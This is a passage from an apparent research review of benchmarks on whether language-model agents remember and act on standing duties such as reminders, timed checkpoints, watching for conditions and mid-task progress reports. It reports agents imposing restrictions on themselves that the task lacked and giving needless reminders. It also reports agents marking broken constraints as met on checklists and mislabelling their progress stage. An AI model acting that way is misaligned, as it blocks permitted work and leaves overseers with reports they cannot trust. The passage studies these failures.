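Memory systems that search past messages and show the model only the closest matches also fail when the trigger doesn't resemble the remark. GPT-4.1 scored 52% across all versions of the tasks with such a search and 60% when it received the whole conversation. In one case, a user who always toasts an anniversary at 4:45 asks what time it is while sorting camera files. Three systems that relied on search found only messages about photography and replied that it was 4:35. A fourth, which kept a short page of important facts permanently in the prompt, mentioned the toast. The missing cue causes a retention failure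 here, because the model can't act on an instruction that the search didn't return.

### Latent risks and assigned duties

In most TriggerBench tasks, the user mentions a fact in passing without asking for a reminder, and the assistant has to work out that the fact will matter later. This differs from following a team's instruction to save a checkpoint every half hour. An assistant that fails a TriggerBench task of this kind may have misjudged what the user wanted.

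The assistant is also not entirely unprompted. Its system prompt includes instructions to watch for forgotten objects, approaching commitments, broken rules and unfinished tasks, and to treat a reminder as better than letting the user forget. This is itself a very vague standing obligation, and each conversation contains only one occasion to act on it.

One comparison comes closer to an assigned duty. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the original remarks so that the user explicitly asked for help, for instance by adding "please give me a heads-up" if they seemed to have forgotten. The rewriting gave no hint of when or how the trigger would come. They then ran GPT-4.1 on both wordings. These are its scores on three of the conditions:

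| Type of task | Clean, 2,500 tokens: implied → asked | Clean, 40,000 tokens: implied → asked | Overloaded, 40,000 tokens: implied → asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongings and states | 57% → 100% | 32% → 81% | 13% → 41% |
| Appointments | 59% → 81% | 26% → 58% | 15% → 33% |
| The user's own rules | 96% → 99% | 90% → 99% | 57% → 84% |
| Interrupted work | 96% → 98% | 73% → 89% | 0% → 23% |

Asking explicitly helped in every cell, often greatly. Some failures on the original tasks were therefore failures to infer a duty, and these shouldn't count against an agent's ability to carry out a duty it was given. The right-hand column is closest to an agent's situation, with an assigned duty, a long context and something else to do at the critical moment. In that column, GPT-4.1 missed most of the reminders in three of the four groups. However, the comparison includes only GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without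 extended reasoning.

### Reminding too readily

A model can raise its score on the clean and overloaded tasks by giving a reminder at every opportunity. The negative controls expose this, as the following scores at 2,500 tokens show:

| Model | Warned, clean | Warned, overloaded | Rightly silent, negative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 69% | 36% | 70% |
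| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 97% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

At high effort, GPT-5.2 caught nearly every live risk but also gave needless reminders in 56% of the negative controls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may learn to remind in all circumstances. Their figures only partly support this. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gave more needless reminders than the standard one, but GPT-5.2 gave just as many with its reasoning switched off. More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.2's results on overloaded triggers without a visible increase in needless reminders. Its readiness to remind seems to come from another part of its training, or from a system prompt that favours reminders.

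Prompt changes that reduced one kind of error tended to increase the other. On a sample of 260 tasks, an instruction to be "hyper-vigilant" raised GPT-4o's warnings from 60% to 88% on clean triggers and from 19% to 65% on overloaded ones, but its correct silences fell from 88% to 53%. Telling GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty raised its correct silences from 42% to 55%. Its warnings hardly changed on clean triggers but dropped from 92% to 57% on overloaded ones. A team that tunes its instructions on cases where the agent isn't busy could therefore miss the harm they do when it is. Liu and Gabriel found a similar trade-off in PM-Bench, where set-ups that caught more of the due tasks often did so by acting too readily.

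### The gap in newer models

*Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, on rules that depend on elapsed time. In one conversation, a user was due to have a tooth extracted under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant had explained that they must stop drinking clear fluids two hours before. When the user asked at 10:05, after the 9:30 cutoff, whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips, Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

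The models answered correctly in 92.4% of cases when asked directly how much time had passed or remained. But when the user was about to break a rule, or had just broken it, and asked about something else, they objected in 30.5% of cases. Rates ranged from 0.1% for GPT-4o mini to 84.9% for Claude Opus 5, with no other model above 48%. False alarms averaged only 2%, even though many of the control cases fell just inside the permitted time, so avoiding needless warnings need not require a model to object so rarely. Claude Opus 5 had the most false alarms, at 7%.

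In a separate set of 33 scenarios, each model answered both kinds of question about the same situation. When a model worked out the time correctly, it still missed the violation in 62.1% of cases. Stating the elapsed time in the system prompt removed the need for arithmetic but recovered fewer than half of the misses. These are again risks in a conversation, but here the rule was usually explicit, and in more than half of the main set the assistant itself had stated it earlier.

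The same gap appears in settings closer to agents. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. When every task needed a tool, the most common error was to recognise the need but not call the tool. In the standard version of Qwen3-235B, this error was 43 percentage points more common than the reverse, calling a tool after judging it unnecessary. In the reasoning version, the difference was only 2 points. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired agents' decisions with factual questions about the same situation and found that the main source of error in every strong system was answering correctly but then acting wrongly. On simulated household tasks, telling one model its next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, a gain that no amount of extra facts could match. This suggests that, for a standing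 obligation, a message such as "save a checkpoint now" would work better than one that only gives the time.

Tests of this kind show that the information was available to the model, but not why the model didn't use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned models and also looked for the information in their internal activity as they moved through simple grid worlds. The information was often present there more reliably than the models' behaviour suggested. The researchers caution that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

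Models can also break limits that they can restate accurately. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with firm limits, then pressed them over six turns to make their proposals more novel or add components. When asked to restate the limits in copies of the conversations, the models did so with 97.3% accuracy. The share of runs in which proposals stretched or broke a limit ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and was higher for every model when GPT-5.4 was. The longest conversation filled about 6% of the context window, so forgetting is not a plausible cause.

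Kruthof calls this pattern "knows but violates", which may overstate the models' understanding. The prompts asked for a closing checklist, and in the five commercial models' runs those checklists mentioned 229 of the limits that the judge had found stretched or broken, marked 223 of them as met, and flagged none. The models could recite a rule without detecting that their own text had broken it. Most of the departures were stretches rather than plain violations. The user's demands also worked against the brief, whereas the duties in the migration don't work against each other.

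### Competing work

GPT-4o's warnings fell from 63% to 22% when the trigger was overloaded, meaning that the user's last message contained the same trigger word for word but also asked for something else. A clean trigger is unusually favourable because the user has made a remark and asked for nothing, so a reminder is one of the few useful things left to say. An agent in the middle of a migration always has a next step to take, so the overloaded score is the better guide to its behaviour.

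*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the company GoodAI, mixes many small tasks into one long conversation. Llama 3 70B scored 8.2 out of 11 on the tasks in isolation but 1.9 out of 10 when they were mixed over a short span. Claude 3 Opus stayed about level, with 8.3 out of 11 and 7.8 out of 10. One test asked the agent to add a quotation to its nth reply from then on. Agents usually failed it by miscounting their replies, often by one, so they were trying to follow the instruction but did so at the wrong time.

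Zhang and colleagues also put a hard math problem between the remark and the trigger. They paired each of 100 clean tasks with all 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, for 3,000 runs of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The model's full reasoning stayed in the conversation. Its warning rate fell from about 76% after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning to about 40% after those that took 50,000.

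They interpret the warnings as a measure of the model's spare reasoning capacity. But the model had finished the problem before the trigger arrived, so nothing was competing with the reminder, and the long working in its prompt could explain the decline even if its capacity was not exhausted. As further evidence, they report that among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of working, the model gave the warning in 47.1% of runs where it had solved the problem and 37.8% where it had not. They call this difference robust, but a simple 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −1 to +19 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the runs share the same few hard problems.

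*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models follow a format rule while doing another task in the same reply. Mittal took 90 writing requests, each with a rule such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase, and appended trivia, multiple-choice questions, one to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Programs checked whether the whole reply obeyed the rule. The study sent over 8,000 prompts to o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

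The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules without the added work. Mittal reports that added work lowered compliance by 2 to 21%, and the detailed results show drops of 1 to 20 percentage points. Five arithmetic problems lowered compliance the most, by 17 to 20 points. Compliance didn't fall steadily as the workload grew, since DeepSeek and Llama both did better with three problems than with one.

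Compliance fell most for rules that required something at the end of the reply. When one arithmetic problem was added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in each of the other two models, while compliance with rules against commas or particular words barely changed. The individual figures are rough because there were only six requests for each type of rule. Mittal argues that a rule such as "never use a comma" applies at every word, whereas a closing phrase is needed hundreds of words after the instruction, when the instruction's influence has weakened.

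The failures that Mittal examined suggest a simpler explanation for many of these cases, which is that the model applied the rule too narrowly, or perhaps as the user meant it, rather than losing it or failing to start on it. One request was for a song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of an article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program marked this as a failure, but a person could easily read the request the same way. Mittal sorted 187 failures into five categories. Four of these, which contain 169 of the failures, largely describe a model that applied the rule to the first task and not to the second. An agent could make the same mistake by logging the changes in the first phase of a migration and taking the instruction to end there.

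The format rules also lowered accuracy on the added tasks, by 3 to 11 points on single arithmetic problems and by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions. o4-mini's accuracy fell much further, from 93% on single problems without a rule to 27% on groups of three with one, but that drop combines the effect of the rule with that of the extra problems. The same model scored 54% on groups of five.

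*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it kept each problem the same and added a small second job, such as counting a keyword or keeping three words in order. Average accuracy across five small open models changed by between +0.2 and −6.5 points, depending on the problem and the added job. Thoroughly scrambling the order of the statements in the mathematics prompts lowered accuracy by 34 points. A light duty therefore seems to cause a real but modest drop in performance on the main task, at least in models of this size.

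### What a reminder adds

Mittal claims that a reminder restores most of the lost compliance. With a reminder, the models obeyed 90 to 100% of the rules, whatever the added work, and usually obeyed more of them than they had with no added work.

The printed prompts show that this condition changed more than the reminder. The prompt stated the rule at the top under a heading in capitals and closed with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above". It also left out the original writing task, a song, so the model had only the summary to write and it was clear which part the rule covered. With one arithmetic problem, replies averaged 317 tokens, against 624 in the condition without the reminder. Mittal acknowledges not having separated the effects of the heading and the closing sentence, but doesn't list the missing task among the limitations. The missing task could easily explain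 why the models did better than they had with no added work.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the closing sentence. Each prompt asked for a short text with one, two, three or five format rules, accompanied by no arithmetic problems, one or three, and Mittal ran every combination with and without the reminder. A reply passed only if it obeyed all the rules. The gains in the two experiments were very different:

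| Model | Average gain, reminder condition as a whole | Average gain, closing reminder alone |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17.7 points | 5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7 points | 2.5 points |

With ten prompts per combination, even the smaller gains are uncertain. They average 3.3 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to +9. Results for individual combinations ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss, about what chance would produce in samples of ten. The reminder may have helped a little, but there is no good reason in these data to expect one added sentence to produce the 13- to 18-point gains of the main experiment.

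The two experiments aren't fully comparable because the smaller one mostly tested several rules at once, which gives a general reminder more to cover. With a single rule and three arithmetic problems, the reminder raised DeepSeek's score from 80% to 90%. A reminder at the end of a prompt also comes just before the model writes, while an agent may not need to act on an instruction until dozens of tool calls later. In experiments described in a later section, reminders did little for reports due in the middle of a task.

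## Duties tied to the clock or to conditions the agent must check

In the migration, the agent can tell from its latest tool result when a log entry is due, but not when a checkpoint is due. The instruction to save a checkpoint every 30 minutes therefore also requires the agent to check the clock often enough, even though that duty is unstated.

Suppose an agent told to save a checkpoint every half hour checks the clock every 20 minutes and counts each half hour from its last save. Nothing is due at 20 or 60 minutes, so it saves at 40 and 80. After eight hours it has saved 12 checkpoints instead of 16, although it never forgot the instruction or ignored a checkpoint it knew was due. Long commands make this worse. If rebuilding an index takes 50 minutes and the harness waits for it to finish, the agent can't check the clock until the half hour has passed. It would have to foresee this and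 save before starting the command.

Other conditions are harder to track than time. Suppose the team also wants to hear if the backup copy of the database falls more than a minute behind the live one. This is a hidden state, which the agent can discover only by querying for it. Most checks will find nothing, because the backup may never fall behind, whereas half an hour is certain to pass. Timestamps also appear incidentally in an agent's prompt, through logs and command output, but a backup's lag rarely does.

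### A simulated week

Liu and Gabriel built PM-Bench to cover all three kinds of trigger. The benchmark spans seven days, each running from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. in 10 to 13 steps, for a total of 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a line or two of story, about making breakfast for example, and picks one of three everyday actions to move on. It can also choose from a menu of further actions that includes tasks due now, tasks due later and lures that are never due. Before choosing, it can query any of 11 channels, including the clock, email, a bank balance and the status of a parcel.

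The week has 81 scored tasks. The story contains the cue for 42 of them, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast. Another 24, such as sending an email at 11:50, depend on the clock, and 15, such as completing a form once a portal posts it, depend on one of the other channels. Liu and Gabriel checked that an agent could do every task on time if it queried everything it needed.

They ran eight models in eight set-ups:

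- The *plain* agent has no extra help.
- The *ledger* agent keeps a list of up to five pending tasks, with the time or cue for each, and rewrites it at every step.
- With the *optional heartbeat*, the agent can turn on a message every 30 or 60 simulated minutes that suggests channels to check. The message doesn't reveal whether anything is due.
- With the two *automatic heartbeats*, the harness turns on the same message every 60 or every 30 minutes.
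- In the *several agents* set-up, three specialists propose queries and tasks, the harness runs all the queries, and a coordinator decides what to do.
- The two *vote* set-ups replay those same runs with the coordinator replaced by a majority or a unanimous vote of the specialists, so they are not fresh runs.

The first three columns of figures below are hit rates across all eight models. The visible-cue rates follow from the published totals.

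| Set-up | Visible cue | Clock | Other channels | False alarms per run | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79% | 46% | 3% | 25 | 60.0% |
| Ledger | 80% | 45% | 2% | 17 | 62.8% |
| Optional heartbeat | 84% | 55% | 10% | 22 | 65.1% |
| Automatic, 60 minutes | 77% | 55% | 11% | 53 | 56.6% |
| Automatic, 30 minutes | 77% | 60% | 16% | 61 | 57.8% |
| Several agents | 45% | 60% | 5% | 34 | 45.2% |
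| Majority vote | 47% | 68% | 17% | 82 | 37.2% |
| Unanimous vote | 39% | 49% | 3% | 35 | 35.3% |

The plain agents completed most of the tasks whose cue was in front of them, fewer than half of those that depended on the time, and 4 of the 120 that depended on another channel. No set-up completed more than 16.7% of the other-channel tasks overall, although the majority-vote set-up completed 33.3% of those that depended on one channel, a waiting list for reservations.

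The paper's abstract attributes its best score, an F1 of 65.1%, to a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the tables 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help. The weakest plain agent, Qwen3-8B, scored 42.0%.

The plain agents rarely checked the channels, making only 106 queries across their eight runs, while checking every channel once per step would have taken 7,040. The F1 score doesn't penalize queries, so the agents had no scoring reason to limit them. Some of the hits on clock tasks may be lucky guesses, since the menu displays the task and the prompt allows the agent to act when it is unsure.

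The ledger raised the average F1 without catching more tasks. The published totals work out to about 358 hits out of 648 both with and without it. The improvement came from false alarms, which fell by a third. The ledger probably didn't increase hits because the test's menu already lists every active task at every step, leaving little to remind the agent of. An agent running a migration has no such menu, so a ledger might help it more, or in a different way.

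The optional heartbeat's lead over the ledger depends on one model, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 42.0% as a plain agent to 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points by which the average rose. Across the other seven models, the ledger averages 65.0%, the optional heartbeat 64.1% and the plain agents 62.6%. Each model went through the week only once in each set-up, so the 30-point jump in Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, may be partly luck.

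The automatic heartbeats increased hits on clock and channel tasks but more than doubled the false alarms. Steps were about 80 simulated minutes apart on average, so a 30-minute heartbeat should have been due before nearly every step, yet the agents made only 203 queries in 640 steps. They seem to have ignored most of the prompts to check, while acting more often on tasks that weren't due. The effect varied a lot between models. With the 30-minute version, GPT-5.4's F1 rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 43.1% to 30.3%.

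Adding agents led to far more checking but worse results. The specialists' proposals led to 1,661 queries, but the coordinator did only 5% of the tasks on the other channels, and its hit rate on visible cues was 45%, against 79% for the plain agent. Either the queries went to the wrong channels or the coordinator used the answers poorly, and Liu and Gabriel lean towards the second explanation. The votes are harder to interpret because the specialists named their candidate tasks before the answers to that step's queries came back. The votes therefore partly reflect guesses, which would explain the 82 false alarms per run.

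Seven of the tasks were due on a later day than the one when the agent heard about them. The plain agents did 44.6% of these and the optional-heartbeat agents 50.0%, a difference of three tasks out of 56. When an update had changed a task's time or cue, no set-up did better than 47.2%. In two of the failures that Liu and Gabriel describe, two duties were due at the same time. In one, GPT-5.4 carried out the action the scene called for but dropped another from an earlier day that was due at the same step. In the other, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at 11:00 and took a routine medicine, but left out a task that someone had moved to that hour. The same could happen in the migration whenever a checkpoint and a log entry are due together.

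The tasks in PM-Bench that most resemble standing obligations are its regular tasks, such as taking a daily medicine. Liu and Gabriel don't report results for these separately, so we can't tell from the test whether agents handle repeated duties better or worse than one-off ones. They also tested only one generated week, which had 81 tasks. Bei and colleagues later evaluated their memory system on a week of the same size, with seven days and 80 steps. PM-Bench scores may partly reflect the quirks of those 81 tasks.

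The week also lacks a demanding primary task. The choice between pouring coffee and toasting bread matters only if the agent gives it in the wrong format, so nothing distracts the agent from its other duties. But several of the models are small and none is among the strongest of late 2026, so today's best agents would probably score higher. The ordering of the three kinds of trigger will probably hold longer than the percentages.

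### Watching for a condition

Agents still have some difficulty with hidden states when their only job is to watch. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as reporting when a share reaches a certain price or applying for a job as soon as one appears that mentions a particular skill. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

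The strongest model tested was GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, which was run with each of two tools. The sleep tool pauses the agent for as long as it chooses, after which the agent has to check the condition itself. The wait_for tool takes a condition written in plain language, checks the page for changes once a second, and queries the model only when the page has changed.

| Longest wait | Tool | Tasks passed | Median cost per task |
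|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | sleep | 68% | $1.17 |
| 10 minutes | wait_for | 75% | $0.23 |
| 40 minutes | sleep | 56% | $4.65 |
| 40 minutes | wait_for | 69% | $0.48 |

Most of the failures with sleep in the 40-minute version happened because the agent gave up before the event. In some of the shorter tasks where nothing was going to happen, the agent treated the instruction to keep watching as a request to check, then stopped and reported that it had found nothing. The agents also slept for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, which is why watching used so many resources.

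In the migration, a tool like wait_for could watch the backup while the agent worked, but the agent would have to point it at the right place. On tasks where the agent had to do more than watch, often by opening messages to find the cue, GPT-5.4 passed 60% with sleep and 50% with wait_for. The drop may be because wait_for checks only the open page, but the difference is about four tasks and could be chance.

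### Agents' sense of elapsed time

A language model can't easily tell how long even its own replies take. The time depends on hardware, tool delays and the network, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, and the prompt describes none of these. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a model that knew its own speed could estimate elapsed time from how much it had written, but only while it was writing.

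Agents can often work out quite accurately how much time has passed from what they read. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07, or 7%. Every transcript they examined contained clues such as timestamps in logs and the durations of tool calls, and many agents searched their own transcripts for them. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of the error in Sol and Astra, and without those questions the three agents' estimates were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

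This result is fairly encouraging for a duty like the checkpoint. The transcript of a database migration is full of timestamps, so an agent that checks how long it has been since the last save will usually get a good answer. But the agents in the experiment were asked about the time, while an agent running the migration has to think of checking it unprompted. Knowing the time may not be enough either, since the models in *Before You Continue* often missed violations even when the prompt stated how long had passed.

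Agents can also misread evidence of how much time has passed. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents sometimes stopped a training run because they mistook total processor time for elapsed time. Processor time adds up the time that every core in a machine spends working, so it can increase many times faster than elapsed time. In four cases the agent claimed that a script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. An agent that made this mistake in the migration would save checkpoints far too often.

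The main experiment in *AgentTime* comes closer to a time-based duty, because the agent has to act on the time without being prompted. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and added a sentence asking the agent to work for the whole of a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times with different periods and could check a clock at any time.

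| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Extra working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It overran the shortest requested durations 79% of the time and stopped before the longest ones 89% of the time. It followed the requested duration much more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

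The difference comes mainly from the models. Astra and Sol ran in the same harness, Codex, and Fable did no better in Codex than in Claude Code. The harness also affected Astra. In a smaller set of runs, it finished on time in 61% of those in Codex and 27% of those in Claude Code, mostly because it overran there. A company that relies on timed duties would therefore have to test its model and harness together.

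Among 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11, was rechecking earlier work in 24, and had apparently finished and put itself to sleep in 14. Sleeping until the hour is up follows the letter of the instruction, and it shows that an agent can arrange to act at a given time, which is most of what a checkpoint requires. But each run had only one time at which the agent had to act, the request was the last thing in the prompt, and the duration was a condition on the primary task itself. A checkpoint due sixteen times in the middle of other work is harder in all three respects.

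An agent can also run out of time within a single reply. In one run, the researchers gave Fable an exam question and asked it to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. An instruction to check the clock between steps could not have helped during those ten minutes, because the thinking was not divided into steps.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone. In one task, the agent must message some colleagues about a cab and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. When the simulated clock ran while the model was thinking, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed none of the timed tasks. When thinking time didn't count, it passed 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow thinking thus explains part of the failure, but both of these 2025 models still failed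 most of the timed tasks when thinking took no simulated time.

Planning around a due time is harder than telling the time because the agent must also estimate how long its work will take, such as before starting a command that might run for 50 minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked their agents to forecast how long whole tasks would take them. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and were usually too long. Overestimating is safer for checkpoints, since an agent that expects a long wait has a reason to save first.

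### Saving work under a time limit

No published experiment appears to have directly measured how often agents save their own checkpoints on schedule. The test would be simple, because the harness can record when each file appears. The existing evidence is indirect and concerns whether saved work is useful more than whether agents save it.

Studies suggest that regular checkpoints are useful because agents sometimes submit worse work than they produced earlier. *SciExam for ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve agent systems six hours to build a model of the El Niño climate cycle, and the harness saved a checkpoint every five minutes. Six systems' final models scored higher than a published one, and eight would have if each system's best checkpoint had counted instead. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both reached their highest scores late in the run and then submitted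 something worse. The agents couldn't see their scores, so they had no sure way of knowing which version to keep. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, found that some agents on an aircraft design task also kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

In these cases, ordinary software saved the copies on a schedule, or nobody did. Benchmarks also give agents little reason to save as they go. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis under limits of 4 to 20 minutes, counts an overrun as a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file. *CheckerBench* (2026) counts only finished work, not intermediate versions, in its analysis of time limits. On either benchmark, an agent that saved something usable halfway through would score the same as one that saved nothing.

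A time limit can also lead an agent to skip another duty. In a case from *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent had under 12 hours to train a model and was then supposed to run an evaluation that did not count towards the limit. It saved the trained model but skipped the evaluation, citing the limit, because it treated the 12 hours as a deadline for everything that used the graphics processor. The agent kept track of the limit throughout but misunderstood what it covered. A single case can't show how common such errors are, but an agent could misread the migration's instructions in a similar way, taking "every 30 minutes" to apply only while it is changing the schema and not while it is testing the result.

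### Following a matter for weeks

When a task lasts days or weeks, the clock matters less than whether the agent returns to unfinished business before a deadline. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated person's affairs for 60 days. Each of its eight worlds contains 24 problems with insurance, housing, work or family, such as an insurer that lists a paid premium as outstanding. The agent gets no list of these problems, so it has to find each one in the records, contact the right people, get approval where necessary and settle the matter in time.

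The harness starts a new conversation every day, so the agent never has to notice that a day has passed. It also supplies the day's events, the agent's saved notes, replies to the agent's earlier messages and any watchpoints, which are conditions the agent has chosen to monitor. The agent still has to decide which matters to take up again.

| System | Identified the problem in time, with evidence | Settled it |
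|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 23.6% |

Astra and DeepSeek identified problems equally well, but Astra settled more of the problems it identified. In the 275 cases where both identified the same problem in time, Astra settled 262 and DeepSeek 207. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five, which may account for some of this difference. Grok took no effective action on 128 of the 289 problems it identified in time.

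Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. In 49.5% of them, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues could also check what was in the prompt at the agent's last opportunity to act for five of the systems, and the main facts were there in 35.5% of those systems' failures.

Of 1,936 failures, 30.2% were attributed mainly to the agent not obtaining or putting together the information, 21.3% to its not taking or adjusting an available action, and 18.9% to its imposing a restriction on itself that the task didn't contain. Another 21.3% had no clear cause.

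A food business run by Gemini illustrates the second cause. An inspection and a pickup overlapped, and on day 10 the agent tried to ask about the conflict, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available, but the agent never tried again, even though both times were still in the prompt and the deadline was a week away. The agent had received no notice that the contact was back, so it needed to check again itself.

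Agents missed far fewer follow-ups when a reply included instructions to send one. In 225 instances, agents received a reply that returned a request for correction or settled only part of the problem, and that specified what to fix and when to follow up. They sent an acceptable follow-up before the deadline every time. These replies were easier to act on partly because they specified the correction as well as the timing. The result still fits the pattern in PM-Bench, where agents mostly acted on cues they could see and seldom looked for others.

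Saved notes sometimes made matters worse. On day 19, Qwen asked for a review of a rent problem, and the system rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that a second record was missing and saved a note to retry when it appeared, although no rule required a second record. On day 24, instead of following up, Qwen reported that it was still waiting for that record, which would never arrive.

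In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly forbade contacting anyone. The model sent a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials. When they corrected the note to allow inquiries and forbid only commitments, the model sent one in all 60. Rewording the false note without changing its meaning had little effect, and the model sent an inquiry in 8 of 60 trials.

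Some agents made the opposite mistake and repeated steps they had already completed, like the older adults who pressed the key twice in McDaniel and Bugg's experiment. Gemini made most of the 106 repeats. In one case, an agent carried out an approved action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried it again on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation rejected the repeats, so they didn't lower the scores, but a real bank might have accepted a second payment.

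Zhang and colleagues also tried one-off reminders on two stalled problems, resuming each problem from a saved state three times with each reminder. A general suggestion to review unfinished work led to no effective action in any of the six continuations. A more specific reminder, which mentioned following up, retrying once a restriction had lifted and trying another permitted approach, led to effective action in one of three continuations for each problem. Only one of those two continuations resolved its problem. In the other, Gemini's scheduling conflict, the agent sent its inquiry on day 22, the deadline, and carried out the agreed solution on day 27. The rates mean little with so few trials, but the delay in this case shows why a reminder has to arrive early enough to leave time for the steps that follow it.

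## Reports that fall due in the middle of the work

The agent doesn't need to check a clock or run a query to know when the migration's phase reports are due. But each report falls due when the agent also has an obvious next step, the first schema change of the next phase, and nothing in the migration stops it from making that change before reporting.

The most direct test of such a duty is *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), which had models repeatedly state during a task which stage it had reached, and compared each statement with the actual state of the environment. Harnesses often depend on signals like these. Of the 17 software packages for building agents that the paper surveyed, 13 normally let the model's output decide whether the loop continues, for example by stopping when a reply contains a completion marker or no tool call. An agent that misreports its progress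 can therefore end its run too early.

### A stage tag on every message

In τ²-bench, an existing benchmark, an agent helps simulated customers of a telecom company or a shop. The benchmark judges success from the state of the simulated system, whatever the agent says about it. Wang and colleagues added one instruction, which was to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage:

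- *Gathering information*: the agent still needs to find something out.
- *Ready to act*: the agent is about to act, and nothing has changed yet.
- *Under way*: something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- *Completed*: nothing remains to be done.

To find the correct tag for a message, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the environment's state. The state doesn't show whether the agent is *gathering information* or *ready to act*, so they accepted either tag until the state first changed.

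Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Seven tagged at least 93% of their messages. The other four, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.8 Max, tagged between 0.6% and 10.1%. Those four ran with reasoning switched off, but so did GPT-5.5, which tagged nearly all of its messages, so that setting alone doesn't explain the low rates.

Among the seven that usually reported, accuracy depended heavily on the stage. These are the shares of messages with a correct tag:

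| Model | Before any change | Under way | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | over 99% | 100% | 48% |

A grader that only counted tags would rate GPT-4.1 as highly reliable, although nearly all the tags it wrote while the work was under way were wrong. Among the five models that did worst at that stage, 82 to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags gave a stage that the task had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. A supervisor reading those tags would usually have thought that the agent hadn't changed anything yet.

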